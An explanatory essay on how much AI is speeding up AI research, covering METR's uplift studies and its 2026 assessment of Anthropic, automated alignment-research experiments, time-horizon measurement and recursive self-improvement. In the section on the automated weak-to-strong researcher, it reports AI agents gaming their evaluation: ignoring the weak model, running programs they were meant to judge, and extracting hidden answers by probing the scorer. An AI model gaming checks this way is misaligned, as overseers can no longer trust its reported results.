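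Another METR project used records of real work instead of an experiment. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions, run by seven of its staff in January 2026. By that measure, the seven worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The person at the top of the range typically had more than two agents running at once. These numbers are best treated as upper limits, because the sessions leave out everything people did without Claude Code and include work they would otherwise have skipped. The project also found that, for one staff member, the number of lines of code explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in the estimated amount of work.

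The newest measurement is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from 30 November. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, or further training, a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

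Because everyone in the pilot used AI, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covers a single task with an easily measured goal, which is where AI tends to do best. But a gain of 1.8 times from one model to a later one is large, and suggests that uplift estimates from early 2026 are too low for the end of the year.

### From faster researchers to faster research

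If AI doubled the speed of every researcher at Anthropic, research would not go twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a coding agent doesn't supply any more chips. Greenblatt's April article has a rough formula for this, in which K is the growth in computing power for experiments:

$$\text{pace of research} = U^{\,0.55} K^{\,0.45}$$

Holding K at 1 isolates the effect of AI. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then multiplies the pace by 1.77, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5.

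Kwa treated the 1.77 as the research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's own calculation has another step. Greenblatt estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't contribute to. Applying the 1.77 to only the other two-thirds lowers the overall speed-up to 1.5, and doubling the pace of progress then requires an uplift of about 5.3.

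| Researcher uplift | Basis | Research speed-up, Kwa's conversion | Research speed-up, with Greenblatt's extra step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Kwa's model, roughly corrected for wordiness | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's simplest model | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll, taken at face value | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The exponent is a guess. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would turn an uplift of 2.83 into 1.4 or 2.1 before the extra step. So even a perfect measurement of how much faster people work wouldn't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR has also estimated the pace directly, from how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate is roughly twice the previous pace,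 with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 that includes every speed-up in the table.

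## Checking whether Claude can do research as well as write code

Kwa's calculation of a 2.83 uplift is based on AI helping only with code. If Claude also doubled the amount of other work researchers did, the same formula would give 4. How much the 80% figure matters therefore depends on whether Claude can do the parts of the job that aren't coding.

Anthropic divides building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. If Claude did all the engineering and none of the research, people would still choose every change to the next model.

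Some research tasks leave the researcher much more to decide than others. Suppose a model is bad at arithmetic. The simplest task is to run an experiment someone else has specified, such as training the model on twice as many worked sums and measuring the difference. Designing that experiment is harder, because the researcher first has to suspect a shortage of worked sums and find a way to rule out other causes. It is harder still to decide whether to use time and computing power on arithmetic when the model has other faults too.

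### Carrying out an experiment

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

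Speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold gain is a little less than three fourfold gains in a row, which would give 64. Later gains are usually harder because the obvious waste is already gone. But Anthropic didn't say how far a person would get in a week. The test shows that Claude far outperforms what a person can do in a working day, but not how it compares with the best that people could do.

The size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic warned in a footnote, so the result doesn't mean that the company trains its models 52 times faster than before. If the code takes 52 minutes and Claude gets it down to one, the speed-up is 52 times, but if engineers had already got it down to 75 seconds, the same finished program would count as a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Companies have good reason to tune their code before an expensive training run,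 so real training is more like the second case. A full-size run also spreads the work over thousands of chips, which creates problems that a small test doesn't have. The comparison between Claude models is more reliable because the test was the same for all of them.

Other results at this level are strong. In CORE-Bench, a public test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

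METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks where success is easy to check. It relied mainly on a speed test in training a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It reached these views in September, before it saw the much larger body of internal information behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which deals with the overall pace of progress.

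### Designing the experiments

Anthropic's staff also give Claude problems without telling it how to solve them. By May 2026 it was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended ones, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic notes that changes in what people ask for can affect the rate in the short term.

A project from April 2026 is a more demanding test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the place of the people. It labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The agents' goal was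 to find a training method that makes the strong model as good as if it had learned from correct labels.

The project scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here A is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, A_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and A_strong is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

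Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum.

This goes well beyond making a given program faster, but the comparison with people favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. They were also tuning other people's methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see their score each time. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best will keep some that were merely lucky, so 97% is probably a little too high.

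Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to be judging. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the company caught and disqualified these entries. Agents also worked out hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

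A better check is whether the agents' methods work on problems the agents hadn't seen. Their best method, developed on chatbot replies, recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding performance worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its training system for commercial models. Performance rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% of the gap, well short of the best. They also suspect that their trial was too crude. The failure shows that success on small models doesn't automatically carry over to large ones, but one rough trial of one method can't rule out that it sometimes does.

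People also made several of the most important decisions. They chose the problem and created the scoring, and Anthropic said it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most problems in the field lack. They gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers.

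In another trial, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began. The results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents seem to have succeeded more by running quick tests of many ideas than by knowing in advance which ones were good. Wen and colleagues suggest that enough variety in the ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. That is plausible when each training run takes less than two hours on a small model, but much less plausible when a single run uses thousands of chips for weeks.

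In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study of ten alignment failures, such as deception, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten in small models without making the models less capable. These methods carried over better than those from April. They also worked on a separate benchmark, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

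Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety and the researchers closed 20%. However, eight hours is little time for a person to do original research, and agents can keep testing for much longer.

Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. That seems to conflict with the April project, where starting directions helped a lot. Those directions may have helped by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing, which even a mediocre hint can do. In both studies, though, someone had already identified the problem and built a way to measure it before the agents began.

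### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic's main evidence on choosing the next step in research comes from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models everything up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

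The 64% comes only from moments when the researcher's choice had gone badly. Someone with worse judgement can often improve on an expert's mistakes, so the figure doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison, and reported in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

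The two results can be combined. If a fraction d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion this often:

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

If one decision in ten is a detour, Claude wins 24% of the time. It wins half the time only if about 68% of decisions are detours, which is implausibly high for a working researcher. The calculation is rough, because the 20% covers several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. Still, it shows how much the headline figure depends on which moments Anthropic picked.

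Hindsight affects both sets, because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but nobody had followed Claude's suggestion. This probably makes the researcher look worse in the first set and better in the second, so Claude and the researchers may be closer than either figure suggests. The 20% does at least show that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so Claude has probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

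*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests something closer to the larger decision. Models were shown pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and asked which proposal in each pair was better. For the answer key, experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores the researchers were confident about and differed by at least two points.

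Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the answer key on 60% of pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have been doing little better than guessing. But it reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

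Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests of agent ability. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which model judges proposals best with so few pairs. But if being a capable agent were enough to make a model good at judging proposals, both should have scored well above chance.

People find this hard too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, so the 77% comes from selecting the clearer cases. The answer key also records the researchers' opinions rather than which proposals worked, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

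### Longer tasks and METR's November update

Real research projects take weeks or months, so it also matters how long a task Claude can complete. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it often finishes them several times faster than the person would.

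To calculate the time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, meaning the task length at which that chance is one half, and β describes how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

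Anthropic's June paper used these measurements to show how fast AI was improving. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, or one doubling every four months.

METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the point where it fails half the time, and these were running out. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By then Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier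 AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The formula shows why. If a model solves 80% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is 64 hours if β is 1 but 32 hours if β is 2. If METR had no tasks longer than that, it would have to estimate β from shorter ones, which the model nearly always solves, and assume that the curve keeps the same shape for longer tasks. A few badly designed tasks could change the estimated time horizon by days.

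Longer tasks would solve this, but they are hard to make. A person needs a working week for one attempt at a 40-hour task, and may fail. Long projects are also less likely to produce a result that a program can mark right or wrong.

METR tried to deal with both problems for publicly available models in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would take, and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

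The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, which many of METR's researchers do for a living. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require deciding whether something is good when no program can check it, as a researcher must when choosing a project.

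A week-long time horizon may also overstate what models can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours could do real tasks of about one hour at that reliability.

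Those ratios are only as reliable as the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR's description of its own tasks gives reason to expect a large gap. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, so that someone new to the project could do them, whereas real research draws on months of earlier conversations and failed attempts. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks.

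## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

If AI had begun to build better AI, models should be improving faster than before. The share of AI-written code doesn't measure that speed. Claude could write every line of code at Anthropic while the company's models improved no faster than in 2024, because computing power or good ideas were scarce. On 5 November 2026, the day the Cybernews editorial came out, METR published an attempt to measure the pace directly.

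### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing for its stock-market debut. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

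METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The scores covered some models that Anthropic hadn't released. As Lorica points out, METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems, so it depended heavily on what Anthropic supplied. It still had far more information than any outsider had when Greenblatt and Kwa made their estimates.

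### The index and its slope

Measuring the pace over several years is awkward because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out. Once models score 98% on a test, it can't register further improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once:

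$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The number a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty scores 73%, and one twenty points above it scores 88%. The second ten points add less to the score, but they count as the same amount of progress. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If a 2024 model and a 2025 model share one benchmark, and the 2025 model shares another with a 2026 model, the formula can compare all three.

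METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, called AECI, which has the advantage of covering unreleased models. But outsiders can't recalculate it, and if Anthropic uses some of the same tests to guide training, its newer models could score higher than their abilities warrant.

With the scores plotted against time, acceleration is a change in slope. A simple way to describe it is a line with one bend, at time t₀:

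$$C(t) = c + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

The index rises by b₁ points a year before the bend and b₂ points a year after it, so the acceleration is b₂/b₁. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that anything changed. Epoch AI's analysis compares straight lines, lines with a bend and several kinds of curve. It uses the Bayesian information criterion to decide whether a bend is justified. This score rewards a close fit but penalises each extra adjustable number in the model.

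"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. Changing the size of a point wouldn't affect the ratio, because both slopes would change by the same factor. But ten points count the same anywhere on the scale, and ten points at the top may not be as useful to someone doing research as ten points lower down, or may be more useful.

### What METR found

Bot Mutiny gives the most complete set of METR's figures, and Lorica gives the same range and the same result for all developers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports the main result.

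| Estimate | Pace compared with before | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main measurement | 1.9 times | AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | Statistical uncertainty in the main measurement |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same question with different ways of analysing the scores |
| All developers | 1.4 times | Models from other companies as well as Anthropic's |
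| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | All the evidence METR saw; it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no acceleration, but it assumes that METR's main method is correct. When the method is varied, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year's progress would be only about five weeks ahead of the old pace. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

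METR gave two possible reasons why the result for all developers is lower than the result for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the Anthropic result is the better guide to its progress. Either way, 1.4 is more relevant to claims about AI progress in general, and 1.9 to claims about Anthropic.

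METR's conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define. Chan and Huamani mention this, but they open by saying, without that qualification, that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models' ability to pass tests could be improving twice as fast as before while their judgement about which research to pursue improves much more slowly, as the results on research proposals suggest.

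Time horizons don't show a similar acceleration. By the figures in Anthropic's June paper, the time horizon of Claude models grew more than 22-fold in the year after March 2024 and eightfold in the year after that. The doubling time reported for recent public models is 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the four months of that second year. If the pace had doubled, it should be about two months. This is weak evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled, because it rests on a handful of models and the second year ended only about four months after METR's turning point. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the title of their November update that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

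### A faster pace or a single jump

A single unusually good model can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and one year the company also trains a much larger model that adds another 12. The gain that year is 27 points, 1.8 times the usual gain, but the next year it is 15 again. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, could have produced a jump of this kind.

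Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit that explanation. The unreleased models don't fit it, because they continue along the steeper line after Mythos. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with a Claude Haiku model, and adding the recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

dprkay redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and found that a middle position fits the data quite well: a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Even on this reading, Anthropic's models are improving considerably faster than before. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and suspected that each pair came from the same underlying model. If so, counting every dot separately overstates how much independent evidence the internal models add.

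A harder objection to answer comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments that had covered METR's assessment by November 2026. In mid-to-late 2024, the pace of the best models across the industry roughly doubled. Most of the speed-up came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. These were trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Nobody attributed the speed-up to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same speed-up a year later.

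That would also help explain the figure of 1.4. If other developers had already sped up in 2024, including them would make the earlier pace look faster and the change since October 2025 look smaller.

METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI matters more to the pace now. But OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, apparently in a roughly straight line and with little help from agents. So the continued rapid improvement of Anthropic's models doesn't by itself show that AI is keeping the pace up. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence from inside the company about where the improvements came from.

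### The other 80%

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. This figure is unrelated to the 80% in Anthropic's June paper, which is the share of merged lines of code that Claude wrote. Claude could write 80% of the code without causing any of the acceleration, if the extra pace came entirely from more computing power.

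The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI sped up research by a factor of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. This is lower than 1.9 because other things had also improved. It is close to the 1.5 to 1.8 that Kwa's simplest model gives with the two conversions.

To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR first had to rule out other causes. Anthropic's computing power and staff were already growing before October 2025, so they can explain a faster pace only if their growth has since sped up. METR had data on both. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the human workforce to be growing at about its old rate. Ajeya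 Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

That leaves AI assistance and advances that people would have made anyway, such as learning to train reasoning models well. METR attributes most of the remainder to AI, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons. Cotra suggests that if AI has doubled the overall pace, researcher uplift may now have to be about 10, far above Kwa's July estimate.

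Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure on different grounds. Researchers use computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI lets them produce ideas twice as fast, a sensible company gives them more computing power so that untested ideas don't pile up. Tadepalli argues that counting this extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

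Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, which Tadepalli also uses, makes the logic easy to follow. If labour and computing power for experiments both double, so does the pace:

$$2^{0.55} \times 2^{0.45} = 1.46 \times 1.37 = 2$$

Labour then accounts for 55% of the growth, measured in logarithms, and computing power for the rest. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the speedup and the computing power. Tadepalli's division is better for predicting what would happen if computing power for experiments stopped growing. His argument also starts from Anthropic's incentives, which don't establish how much extra computing power its researchers got.

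### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted information, but Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR added a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

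Readers can examine the change in AECI's slope fairly easily, because the chart is public and people have already redrawn it in several ways. For the 80% figure, they have little to go on besides METR's judgement. The same is true of METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence therefore probably doesn't include a decisive measurement.

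Readers still have some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had no financial stake in the answer and a record of criticising Anthropic's claims. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People are more persuasive when private data changes their minds than when it confirms their predictions. But the team wasn't unanimous. The summary of Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the estimate of about twice the earlier pace to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

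It isn't obvious whether the redactions make Anthropic's progress look faster or slower. A company about to sell shares might want to seem to be speeding up, but one facing calls for regulation might prefer to look slower. Anthropic's stated reason is believable, since competitors would value a list of what speeds up its research. That also makes a company least willing to publish the evidence most useful for checking the claim.

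### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how much danger its models pose and why. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Besides objecting to the staff survey, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small sample.

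METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

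In April, in the technical document published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the overall effect of AI on its research as "well short of" a doubling. A doubling mattered because of the threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and excludes increases caused by faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

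In that report, Anthropic acknowledged signs that its models were accelerating research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

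METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to give early warning of a change, implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already have passed 2.

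METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had relevant evidence but described it in a way that understated how close the company was to its own limit. In February, METR's main complaint had been that Anthropic had too little evidence for a sound conclusion.

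Mowshowitz cites a later estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, from the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. By 10 November, Anthropic had announced in its securities filing that it had met the threshold.

Cotra had already concluded on 6 November, from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She relied on the observed pace of progress, while Anthropic relied on expected progress, which its policy also allows. The filing therefore doesn't confirm METR's measurement, and a company can meet the threshold before its pace has doubled. AI also needn't have caused the whole doubling, so the 80% share that METR guesses would be enough, and Tadepalli's lower share might be too.

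## Judging the argument that AI could come to build its own successors

Even if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could stay at its new level. The argument for recursive self-improvement is that it will keep rising:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI.
2. That work produces better AI sooner than people would have managed alone.
3. Better AI can do a larger share of the work, and do it faster.
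4. So each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates until people no longer drive it.

The 80% figure is evidence for step 1, though only for code. METR's estimate of the pace is evidence for step 2, and the growing share of research that Claude leads is evidence for step 3. Step 4 is a prediction that combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. AI might take over all the research and still make slow progress because the good ideas had run out, or progress might accelerate for years while people chose every project.

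### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good published an early form of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

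Good's argument started with a machine that was already better than every human. Today's version starts with AI that does only part of the work, so its proponents have to show that many partial contributions would add up to an intelligence explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong even for the machine he imagined. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short.

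The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it. People still use it to mean different things. Ord applies it even when people do almost all the work, while Anthropic reserves it for AI that develops its successor by itself. That is how OpenAI could report "early signs" of it, as *RSI Is the New AGI* notes, while Anthropic wrote that it hadn't arrived.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The question is fair, because Claude works on later models, not on itself, but the argument requires only that the next model be better at AI research than the last. Salvaggio also calls the idea speculative and links it to the AI investment boom, noting that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

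### When acceleration sustains itself

Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, and no explosion followed. So a feedback loop can lead to an explosion only if each round of improvement adds enough to the next.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. AI's efficiency is the amount of research it can do with a given amount of computing power, so doubling it is like doubling the research staff. But the easy ideas are found first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last.

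*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the returns to research effort, r, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Suppose it took 100 units of research to reach today's AI, and the AI now does 100 units a year. For simplicity, suppose it improves only each time total research doubles. The first doubling takes 100 more units, which is a year's work, and the second takes another 200.

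If r is 1.2, the AI is now 2.3 times as efficient, so it does 230 units a year and finishes the 200 in about ten and a half months. The tenth doubling takes three and a half months, and all ten take less than six years. If r is 0.8, the AI is only 1.74 times as efficient after the first year, and the next doubling takes almost fourteen months. The tenth takes three and a half years, and all ten take twenty. With T for the time a doubling takes, the rule is:

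$$T_{\text{next}} = 2^{\,1-r}\; T_{\text{last}}$$

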